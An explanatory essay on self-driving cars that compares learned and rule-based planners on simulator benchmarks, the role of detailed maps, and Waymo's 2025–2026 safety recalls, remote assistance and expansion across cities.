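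Learned planners have since caught up. *CaRL* (2025) presents a planner trained by trial and reward. One version scored 93.9 and 93.1 on the ordinary scenarios, making it the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) runs PDM-Closed alongside a learned planner, discards any path it expects to end in a crash, and picks the best of the rest. It scored 95.6 and 94.2 on the ordinary scenarios and 54 on interPlan. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did best on the rare scenes, scoring 70.9 on interPlan and 94.2 on the ordinary scenarios. Its planner was trained without any examples of human driving, through 2.4 billion simulated kilometres of self-play, in which copies of the same software drive every car.

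Rule-based planners no longer score highest on nuPlan unless they are combined with another method. But all of these planners were given a perfect map, so the improvement from 42 to 71 on rare scenes came from better driving with the same map knowledge.

### Taking the map away

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested sixteen textbook planners with and without a map. On nuPlan, where the planners had a map, the best one followed the mapped route and scored 90. The second test used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. There the planners had no map and relied on UniAD, an end-to-end driving network, to detect cars in the images, forecast their movements and roughly outline the drivable road.

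The best textbook planner scored 41.8 out of 100 on HUGSIM, against 32.0 for the learned planner inside UniAD working from the same detections. So hand-written planning can still work without a map. The car left its route more often at turns, though, because UniAD's outline of the road often missed the branch it was supposed to take. A map would show that branch at an unfamiliar left turn, and nothing in this test supplied the information instead.

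The fall from 90 to 41.8 does not measure the value of the map, because the two simulators score driving differently and HUGSIM also removed perfect perception. Following the mapped line usually beat searching for a path when a map was available, partly because searched paths cut through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises. Searching won without a map, but HUGSIM does not penalise driving on the wrong side of the road.

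Xiong and colleagues made a closer comparison. They froze their self-play planner, which uses a detailed map and the true positions of other cars, and trained a camera-only "student" to choose the same actions from images. Across all 436 HUGSIM scenarios, the planner scored 0.562 and the student 0.548, so removing both the map and perfect perception lowered the score by only about 2.5 per cent.

This is the best result for driving without a map in any of these experiments, but the student received the end point of the recorded route as its goal, which reveals a good deal about where the road goes. Its training images also included 300,000 frames rendered from the test scenes, though these covered only a tenth of the length of the routes. And the original planner had learned to drive with maps, so the student still depended on them indirectly through its training. Xiong and colleagues decided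 against drawing a map from the images and giving it to the original planner, because that planner had trained on clean data and was sensitive to errors in its input.

### Drawing the map from live images

Many researchers have worked on systems that map the road as the car drives. A car that could do this accurately would not need a stored map. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the main systems work. A network first extracts features from each camera image, then moves them onto a grid of the ground seen from above. The second step is harder because a photograph does not record distance. HDMapNet, an early system, learned this conversion from examples. MapTR uses the known geometry of the cameras, along with learned attention, to find the parts of the images that match each patch of ground.

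Last, the network turns the grid into lines. HDMapNet needed a hand-written step for this. MapTR directly outputs objects, each a series of points with a label such as lane divider, road boundary or pedestrian crossing, so engineers can train the whole system at once.

The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP. The scoring program pairs each drawn line with a real one and measures the Chamfer distance between them, which is roughly the average gap from points on one line to the nearest points on the other. A drawn line counts as correct if the gap is below a threshold. Average precision (AP) is high only if the network finds most of the real lines and draws few false ones. For each type of line, the program averages the result over three thresholds, in metres:

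$$\text{mAP} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\text{AP}_{0.5} + \text{AP}_{1.0} + \text{AP}_{1.5}\right)$$

It then averages over the types. A lane divider drawn 70 cm out of place fails the first test and passes the other two. Even a perfect score would show accuracy only to within half a metre, while Waymo and Mobileye work to about 10 cm. The score also doesn't measure whether the map shows which lane leads where and which traffic light governs it, two of the main things a car would use a map for at a junction.

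Lilja and colleagues found a more basic problem. The two standard driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, cover small areas, and their makers split them into training and test sets by time, so the test sets include streets that also appear in the training sets. Lilja and colleagues split the data again by location. The table shows the effect on MapTRv2, the successor to MapTR.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
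|---|---|---|
| Test images taken within 5 m of a training image | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| mAP, original division | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| mAP, new streets in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| mAP, cities kept out of training | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Two further observations suggest that the cause is memory of particular places. With the original division of the data, MapTR drew a side road that was not visible in any of the images, and a lane divider hidden behind trucks. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on familiar streets and by no more than 0.7 on new ones.

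A "mapless" network may therefore hold a map in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It would recognise the street and recall the lanes, much as a mapped car does, but nobody could inspect this map, and engineers could not correct one moved kerb without retraining. A good drive through a city where a company collected its data would be weak evidence that the car can drive in another. The drop was smaller on Argoverse 2, which covers six cities and 17 square kilometres, compared with two cities and five square kilometres for the other dataset. This suggests that more varied data reduces the problem. A company with a very large fleet may have reduced it much further, which could be checked by testing the car on streets the fleet has not recorded.

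### A car that drives from memory

A network that drives might not memorise streets the way a network that draws maps does. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested this in *Driving on Memory* with DrivoR, an end-to-end model that plans from camera images. When they removed Pittsburgh from its training data, its score there rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, removing two towns from the training data left the score at about 61. For this model at least, memorised streets do not explain the results. One possible reason is that choosing a path for the next few seconds takes much less detail than drawing every line on the road.

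In the main experiment, the researchers replaced the model's camera input with stored impressions of up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. The model had information about the road and how busy the place tends to be, but could not see the traffic in front of it. Another version used a detailed map instead of the stored impressions. Every version also received the car's speed and the route instruction.

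| What the model had besides its own motion | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 |
| Detailed map | 86.6 | 40.8 | not tested |
| Nothing | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM, which scores a planned four-second path from a recorded scene, a car with a good memory but no cameras came within three points of one with cameras. Löwens and colleagues take this mainly as a criticism of the test. The car's starting speed often shows that the human was already braking, and a cautious driver seldom hits anything in four seconds. On Bench2Drive, where the car starts from rest and drives whole routes among other traffic, the car relying on memory finished only 21 of 220 routes without an infraction. In a third simulator, when researchers inserted extra vehicles, it scored 28.1, while a version with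 neither cameras nor memories scored 39.2.

In the same results, a map recovered about two thirds of the performance the model lost on NAVSIM v1 when its cameras were removed. This fits Waymo's account of what the software doesn't have to work out when it has a map.

Drawing a better map also does not reliably produce better driving. *MAP* (2025) found that switching off the outputs of several modules in an end-to-end baseline made its planning only marginally worse. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) reports that the version of its model with the smallest planning errors and fewest collisions drew lanes less accurately than two weaker versions. These are open-loop planning results, so they are no better a guide to driving than the ones above. But they suggest that a network can plan from road information that it never turns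 into an accurate map, and that a low map-accuracy score (mAP) does not by itself show that a car cannot drive.

### When the map is wrong

The map was correct in all of the nuPlan experiments. For *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2022) built the first dataset for detecting when a map is wrong, by searching thousands of hours of recordings from more than nine months of a self-driving fleet's operation. In one example, a crew has stripped the old lane paint from the road, leaving faint dark strips, and the map still shows the old lanes. Real changes are rare, so Lambert and Hays trained their models mostly on simulated ones, which they made by altering correct maps so that they disagreed with the sensor data. The models could then recognise real changes too. Karpathy's remark that detecting changes is "extremely difficult" was fair in that real examples are scarce, but engineers can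 easily simulate more.

Detecting a change in the road helps only if the software then relies on its sensors. *NavMapFusion* (2025) tested this with a network that draws a detailed map from sensor data, using an ordinary navigation map as a hint. The drawings got worse as the researchers deleted more of the hint's roads, and once more than 70 per cent were missing, they were worse than with no hint at all. The network sometimes left out parts of the road visible to its sensors because the hint did not contain them. This is the danger in the earlier stop sign example, where old information overrides a correct reading.

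The result still supports using maps, because a damaged map beat no map until 70 per cent of its roads were missing, and a real map never loses that many between updates. Deleting a tenth of the roads at random during training also made the network less dependent on the map, with little loss of performance when the map was complete. Misplaced roads may do more harm than missing ones, though, because the software could follow a lane drawn in the wrong position.

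What goes into the map matters too. *D2HDMap* (2026) found that a network given a stored map of dividers, crossings and kerbs, and then asked to draw those same features, scored very well with the map and much worse without it, probably because it had learned to copy the map. The researchers instead supplied only the drivelines, the unpainted paths that vehicles follow through a junction. Because this map contained only what the sensors cannot see, the network still had to detect the visible features from sensor data. Removing the drivelines lowered mean average precision (mAP) by 7 points.

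Learned models can also rely too little on a map. *Path Diffuser* (2025) altered the shape of the roads in the map and had a traffic model generate plausible movements. One version often sent cars straight ahead, off the altered lane, as if the road had its usual shape. Supplying candidate paths built from the lane itself corrected most of these errors. How much the software relies on its map therefore depends on its training, which can make it rely too much or too little. These three studies measured drawn lines and simulated traffic, so they don't show how often an outdated map would make a car crash.

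### What a few seconds in a simulator leave out

The 1,118 ordinary nuPlan scenarios last 15 seconds each, which adds up to less than five hours of driving. Xiong and colleagues cite an American crash rate of about one collision in 16,000 hours, so a planner could pass every scenario and still be far more dangerous than a person. No planner passes them all. Mosaic, which combines two planners with a collision check, still caused 16 crashes on nuPlan, down from 25 for either planner alone. The simulator is probably responsible for some of these, because an obstacle can suddenly appear when the car gets ahead of the recorded driver, and pedestrians keep walking along their recorded paths whatever the car does.

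Good driving can also score lower than bad driving. HUGSIM's hardest level includes cars that will hit the test car whatever it does. Xiong and colleagues found that a program that accelerates in a straight line scores 0.227 there, while their student model, which waits for oncoming cars as a person would, scores 0.162. Training a planner on the score can also make the ride rougher. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examined a planner that its developers had trained to raise its nuPlan score. The score rose, but so did the peaks of jerk, the sudden changes in acceleration that passengers feel.

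These tests also leave out much of what the argument is about. HUGSIM inserts only cars, so it has no police officer waving traffic through a red light. nuPlan gives the software the position of every road user, so the software never has to recognise anything and cannot mistake the moon for a traffic light or a painted wedge for a lane. The longest of these simulated drives lasts a couple of minutes, so the tests don't show what happens as a map goes out of date over weeks.

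## How driverless cars cope with situations nobody planned for

Driverless taxis encounter situations that planning software never meets in a simulator, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Since late 2025 Waymo has filed a series of safety recalls after its cars mishandled school buses, a flood, roadworks and police officers. (In the United States, a software update that fixes a safety defect counts as a recall, even if the cars don't go to a garage.) In several of the filings, Waymo explains what the software had detected and why the car still did the wrong thing, so it is possible to work out what knowledge was missing.

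### Stopping, or asking a person

When a Level 4 car can't interpret a scene, it can stop or ask a person off-site for help. Its software therefore doesn't have to resolve every situation, but it must detect the ones it can't interpret. It may also need to interpret its surroundings fairly well to choose where to stop, because stopping works on a quiet street but is dangerous on a freeway and could block fire engines outside a fire station.

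Companies call the off-site help remote assistance. Waymo's assistants can choose a lane for the car or propose a path for it to consider, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). They don't steer. Only Waymo's Event Response Team, which works from the United States and deals with crashes, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Hawkins reported in *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* that Tesla was the only company to say its remote operators may control the vehicle.

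In February, Waymo (2026) said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The cars drove over four million miles a week. How often the assistants step in is not public. US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance, and none disclosed that figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

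Staffing limits how much help the cars can get. With 70 people on duty around the clock, assistants work a total of 11,760 hours a week. If the cars average 20 mph, they drive about 200,000 hours a week, so assistants can attend to them for at most 6 per cent of that time. People are therefore not secretly driving Waymo's cars. But at ten seconds a question, the same 70 people could answer about one question for every mile driven, so the figures don't show that requests for help are rare.

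All seven companies told Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice from an assistant. His office doubted this because of an incident beside a school bus in Austin.

### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software had this rule, and in the autumn of 2025 its cars stopped, but some then drove on while the arm was still out.

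Waymo explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software also had instructions to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that, the software sometimes classed the waiting Waymo as blocking the bus, and the instruction to clear the way overrode the instruction to wait. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

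Both instructions were sensible on their own. A person doesn't need to be told which one takes priority, because a bus with its arm out plainly isn't trying to leave. Waymo's engineers added that priority in an update that reached every affected car by 17 November, 18 days after the company decided to send it out.

According to School Bus Fleet, the Austin school district counted five more violations after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. That can't explain what happened on 12 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. Land Line reports that the car then sent remote assistance the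 question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's arms were still out.

The fallback worked as intended until that answer, since the car stopped and asked. The person who answered wrongly had general intelligence but was judging the scene from another state. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so understanding a school bus doesn't guarantee stopping for one.

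In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the incidents it had counted came after the 2025 update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The lack of citations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools close for the summer and a car is cited only if somebody catches it. Still, a whole autumn of mornings with no citations would be odd if nothing had improved.

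### A city without traffic signals

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic signals along major roads. Waymo's software had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how a backlog of these requests caused delays that added to the traffic jams. According to Machine Herald (2026), which summarised reporting by TechCrunch, nearly 1,600 Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more, and people had to move over 60 of them by hand. A 911 dispatcher who rang the company's line for emergency crews waited on hold for 53 minutes.

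A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose 70 assistants serve 1,000 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car asks once an hour, about 17 requests arrive each minute and no queue forms. If the power fails and each car asks once every five minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 13 minutes to reach a person. One assistant can cover dozens of cars only while the cars need help at different times.

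A driver who passes a second junction with dead traffic lights works out that the power is off and that the lights at the next one will probably be out too. Waymo's software handled each junction separately, and during the blackout the company told the whole fleet to pull over and park. Its remedy, Smart Cities Dive reported, was to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so they are told about an outage instead of inferring it.

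Stopping did not work well when so many cars did it at once. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. That is difficult if the company's software and assistants deal with each car separately. The power cut also took down mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't get remote help.

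### Water, cones and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in, Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The software had already flagged the water, so better sensors would not have helped. It should simply have kept the car out of water that might be too deep. Waymo did not give a cause in its filing. One plausible explanation is that the software also treated stopping on a fast road as dangerous and weighed the two risks badly. If so, the "hints" that Waymo hopes to get from its vision-language model could fail in the same way, because a correct hint does not help if the planner gives it too little weight.

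As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. So maps helped, although the original failure had nothing to do with a kerb or lane missing from them.

Problems with freeway roadworks have proved harder to fix. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo stopped freeway driving after each set of incidents. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) it attributed the Bay Area incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A software update made the cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one.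 Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures beforehand, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

Waymo cars again entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, and it reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

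These incidents give some support to Musk's complaint that a car with a map fails when the road changes. Waymo had answered that its cars notice such changes, and cones should be an easy case. Waymo does not blame the map, and a car without one might also drive between cones. But each time, the stored map presumably showed an open lane where cones marked a closure.

### Police officers and fire crews

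The day after the three cars entered the closed lanes, another Waymo caught up with a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so a crew can clear something from the road ahead. The Waymo tried to overtake them, briefly using the shoulder, until the police blocked it.

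In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes first encountering a traffic break after moving to California. Hogan had never heard of one and was confused, but slowed down and stayed behind the officer, reasoning that someone swerving with police lights on probably didn't want other drivers to race. Hogan had no map of the event and no rule for it, but still did the right thing the first time. Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of what people mean when they say that driving takes general understanding. It is a weaker example of a situation nobody could have anticipated, because anyone who drives on California's freeways for long enough will encounter a traffic break.

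Waymo's other November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Jiemian News' *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese report on NHTSA's notice, adds that the cars could stop for a hand signal and then fail to stay stopped. These accounts suggest that the software dropped an instruction once it could no longer detect the person who gave it. Waymo's software can account for a car hidden behind a truck, but it seems not to have done the same for an officer's instruction. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

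Emergency crews had been complaining about driverless cars for months. San Francisco's fire chief said that Waymo cars frequently blocked fire station exits, and officials in Austin discussed a driverless car that had delayed an ambulance for about two minutes, according to AI Directory, a news aggregator. On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to driverless car developers about vehicles that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked fire crews, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026)). He demanded solutions by the end of the month. His letter named no company, but its details pointed to Waymo, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

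Morrison also wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" This is a fair objection to treating such failures as part of the long tail of rare events, since ambulances are an everyday sight in cities. The hard part is responding well to the particular way an ambulance is parked.

### Failures without a detailed map

The Tesla that slowed for a low moon and the one that crashed at a motorway exit made mistakes about signals and lanes, which a detailed map records. None of the Waymo recalls described here involved an imaginary traffic light or a misread lane marking. A map seems to prevent mistakes about fixed things, but not mistakes about people and temporary things.

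Two incidents can't support much more than that, especially since people usually cite them to show what maps are good for. The public record is also lopsided, because a supervised Tesla's mistake often ends with the driver taking the wheel and no recall. Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin are a better comparison, but Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers to the agency's July 2025 questions about them confidential, and no public version was available, according to Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

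### What would have prevented each failure

The table sorts Waymo's cases by the simplest thing that would probably have prevented them.

| Failure | What would have prevented it | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | A map that included planned closures | Began checking for planned closures |
| Bay Area cars driving between cones | A rule putting closed lanes ahead of other hazards, and better recognition | Updated the software, then left freeways |
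| Cars setting off beside school buses | A rule ranking one instruction above another | Added the ranking |
| School bus passed in January 2026 | A correct answer from the assistant | Says it has had no citations since March |
| Flooded road | A rule against entering deep water | Excluded risky roads and weather |
| San Francisco power cut | Understanding that the whole area had lost power | Gave cars information about outages |
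| Officer hidden from view | Understanding that an order still applies | Updated the software |
| Police traffic break | Understanding what the police were doing | Left freeways |
| Blocked or disrupted emergency crews | Mostly understanding what the crews needed | Trained emergency crews, and improved responses in roadworks |

By this count, a better map would have prevented one kind of failure, an added rule three, and wider understanding four, while a person's mistake caused the remaining one. Someone else could classify several of these differently, because with hindsight nearly every failure looks like a missing rule. A rule that hand signals last until the officer cancels them would have covered the case of the hidden officer, and an engineer who knew about traffic breaks could have written "never overtake a police car that is weaving across the lanes".

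A fairer test is whether the rule existed before anything went wrong. Texas drivers already had to stop for school buses, and driving into deep water was already known to be dangerous. In both cases Waymo's software recognised the important thing in the scene but gave it too low a priority. The failure was in weighing rules against each other, which a longer rulebook or a better map would not necessarily fix. A final check could fix it if engineers banned the car from passing an extended stop arm, whatever the rest of the software calculated. Waymo's path checker is the natural place for such a ban.

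### Testing cars on rare scenes

Waiting for failures on the road is a slow and risky way to learn about them, so Waymo has published a set of rare scenes on which researchers can test their models. *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in all, of situations that occur less than 0.03 per cent of the time. It tests end-to-end models that plan from camera images. Most such tests measure how far the model's path is from the human driver's, which penalises good alternatives when there are several ways round a fallen tree. Waymo instead had people rate possible paths, and its Rater Feedback Score uses these ratings to score a model.

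If the 0.03 per cent is a share of driving time, someone who drives an hour a day encounters at most six or seven minutes of such scenes a year. Waymo's fleet, which drives about 200,000 hours a week, could encounter 60 hours of them every week. So the benchmark covers the less extreme rare situations, which a fleet meets routinely. The situations that determine whether driverless cars have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers may be far rarer.

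The test is also open-loop, and its segments average about 11 seconds, so a car could get full marks for stopping correctly for a school bus even if it set off again a little later.

The InterPlan benchmark lets the planner control the car, and the best planner now scores 70.9 out of 100. But the planners never have to recognise roadworks from sensor data, and Waymo's cars had trouble with roadworks partly because they did not recognise them.

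### Whether patching can keep up

Hogan expects engineers to solve such problems as they come, as new drivers do, and thinks that "recall by recall" Waymo's cars will learn to behave. The argument has some merit, since Waymo corrected over 3,000 cars in under two weeks, whereas a person who learns not to pass a school bus teaches nobody else. The failures have also been rare for the amount of driving. The fleet probably drove at least 23 million miles during the 40 days this autumn in which the 11 closed-lane incidents happened, or about two million miles per incident. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take around 170 years to drive two million miles. Counting only freeway miles would be fairer and would give a higher incident rate.

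The construction-zone record is the strongest evidence against Hogan's optimism. Waymo found the problem in April, fixed it, found it again in May, updated the software in June and was off the freeways again by November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted this as the second halt to freeway rides in California in a year. Patches can also cause failures, as when a software update started the trouble with school buses. That update is a practical example of the argument by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that every software change makes earlier miles weaker evidence of safety.

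The incidents also come in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three on 9 November. If one person misreads some cones, the next driver will probably read them correctly, but a second Waymo has the same software as the first and is likely to make the same mistake. Waymo can correct every car at once, but they all share the fault until somebody notices it.

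Several of Waymo's fixes limited what the cars attempt, such as by keeping them off freeways and away from roads that may flood. That is reasonable for a Level 4 service, and probably the right choice while engineers work on something better, but it doesn't make the cars more capable, and a Level 5 car couldn't rely on it. Only the fixes that changed how the cars behave, such as those for school buses and hand signals, help show whether patching could eventually produce a car that drives anywhere. The school-bus fix has had mixed results so far, and the hand-signal fix is only a month old.

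The engineers had planned for school buses, police officers and closed lanes, but the cars handled them unreliably. These recalls are therefore evidence that familiar situations are harder than they look, and they don't prove that there are endlessly many unfamiliar ones.

Waymo's own logs could help to tell the two apart. Suppose again that the $n$th most common kind of odd situation occurs once every $10n^2$ hours. After $T$ hours a fleet will have met roughly $\sqrt{T/10}$ kinds, so four times as much driving doubles the number. If instead each kind is half as common as the one before, four times as much driving adds only about two. Engineers could count the new kinds of failure each time the fleet's total mileage quadrupled. There are too few public recalls to do this with, and a good part of them are repeats. Two recalls concern closed freeway lanes, and NHTSA's latest school-bus inquiry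 concerns behaviour that Waymo had already recalled its cars to fix.

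## What services that rely on detailed maps have achieved

The incidents behind Waymo's recalls happened in a service that now gives more than half a million paid rides a week. No other American company has run driverless cars on this scale in cities it mapped first.

### From one suburb to fifteen cities

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. The public could first hail its cars without a driver in October 2020, in about 50 square miles of suburbs around Chandler, near Phoenix, where the roads are wide and it seldom rains. The service opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. By then Waymo was giving over 100,000 rides a week and had driven more than 25 million miles without a driver, according to Fortune (2024).

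Waymo (2026) reported 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas when it announced a $16 billion funding round in February 2026. It has since expanded to 15 areas by adding Nashville, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. Waymo lists 15 more American cities as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Abroad, it is testing in London and Tokyo and has announced plans for Munich, Singapore, Madrid and Toronto.

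| Area | Cars | Square miles served |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 120 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | over 300 | 150 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 |

*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces these Bloomberg figures for 1 September. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five cities. Including 24 square miles in Las Vegas, the service covers roughly 1,850 square miles, or about 0.05% of the country's land. It has not included freeways since November.

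Rides have grown more slowly than the list of cities. They quadrupled in the 16 months to February 2026. By October, according to Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, they had passed half a million a week, perhaps a quarter more than in February, though Waymo had more than doubled its number of cities. The new cities have few cars, so they add little. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports the state regulator's count of 1,528,823 driverless rides in September. That is about 357,000 a week, so something like 70 per cent of Waymo's rides were still in California, nearly all of them presumably in the two areas it mapped years ago. (Herger's guess of four million rides a month nationally looks far too high. He started from 1.4 million in the Bay Area alone, which is almost the regulator's figure for the whole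 state.)

### How long a new city takes

If mapping held Waymo back, as Karpathy's argument about cost implies, each new city should take a long time to open, with most of the delay before the map is finished. The table shows an early city, one from the middle period and a recent one. Each starting date is when Google or Waymo announced work in the area, though some mapping in Los Angeles took place earlier.

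| City | Work announced | First outside riders without a driver | Open to anyone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | April 2016 | late 2019 | October 2020 | 54 months |
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | March 2024 | November 2024 | 25 months |
| Tampa | November 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 | 11 months |

Waymo took about a year in Denver to go from the first manual driving to the first riders. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa began opening gradually in the same week, so Waymo is also preparing several cities at once. Tens of thousands of people had already signed up.

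By a rough estimate, the survey driving takes up a small part of even 11 months. If a built-up square mile has 20 miles of street, Tampa's first 50 square miles would have 1,000 miles, and driving every street three times in both directions would take 6,000 miles. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish in six days. Labelling and checking the map must take longer, but Waymo has automated much of that work.

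Much of the delay also comes after the map is in use. Waymo first drives a city with a specialist at the wheel, then carries only its own employees, then invites people from a waiting list, and finally opens the app to everyone. On 8 July Waymo said it would soon take the specialists out of its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and three of the four had public riders eight weeks later. The last stage took longer in Dallas and Houston, which both took their first riders in February and opened to everyone in August. For those six months Waymo limited who could ride, even though its maps were already good enough for driverless rides.

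The price of the maps also doesn't look like a serious obstacle. At Shashua's figure of $10 million a city, surveying all 15 would have cost $150 million, less than 1 per cent of what Waymo raised in February. Updating the maps adds to that cost, but the cars are a large expense too. If a finished car costs $100,000, the 100 cars in Dallas cost $10 million, the same as Shashua's price for mapping the city, and the Bay Area fleet cost 12 times as much.

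### Permits, cars and customers

Regulatory approval was the last thing Waymo needed before opening in San Diego. California's regulator approved service there in mid-August, along with a wider area around San Francisco and Los Angeles (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The final approval was reported on 21 August (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego*), and 11 days later Waymo was carrying the public. The company announced that anyone could ride there from 14 October (Waymo, 2026). The same state decision covered Sacramento, which still had no public service in the autumn, so a permit isn't enough either. Waymo announced in March 2025 that it meant to open in Washington, D.C. in 2026, but the city's law required a person in the driving seat, and Washington is not among the 15.

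Waymo will take longer to start service in Toronto than in any recent American city. It announced in October 2026 that it hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028, a wait about twice as long as Tampa's. Toronto's streets are no harder to survey, so Canadian rules and winters are likelier reasons for the longer wait. Denver is the first of Waymo's cities with regular heavy snow, and its first winter of public service has only just begun.

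Waymo also tests for longer than it maps. Paoletto describes closed-course trials followed by phased tests on public roads, and Waymo repeats some of this process for each new kind of driving. When Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, it was about to start driverless testing on the city's freeways, which it called the final step before offering those routes to riders. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that mapping and tests with specialist drivers in Munich would both begin within weeks, so the two can overlap.

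Stumpf cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The November recall covered 4,488 cars, so Waymo would have to add about 3,500 in under two months to reach the first goal. It also needs depots, and people to clean and charge the cars.

Hubbard found that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 per cent of their California miles between July and September, up from 41.1 per cent the quarter before. Miles rose 18 per cent while rides fell 3 per cent, probably in part because the earlier halt to freeway driving made trips slower. Hubbard also suggests that the fleet grew ahead of demand and that cars were moving into position for new areas. The same filings include a figure for California that the companies withheld from Senator Markey: remote staff helped a stopped car about once every 200 miles. That rate did not change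 between the two quarters, so the cost of help still rises with every mile, whether or not the car has a rider.

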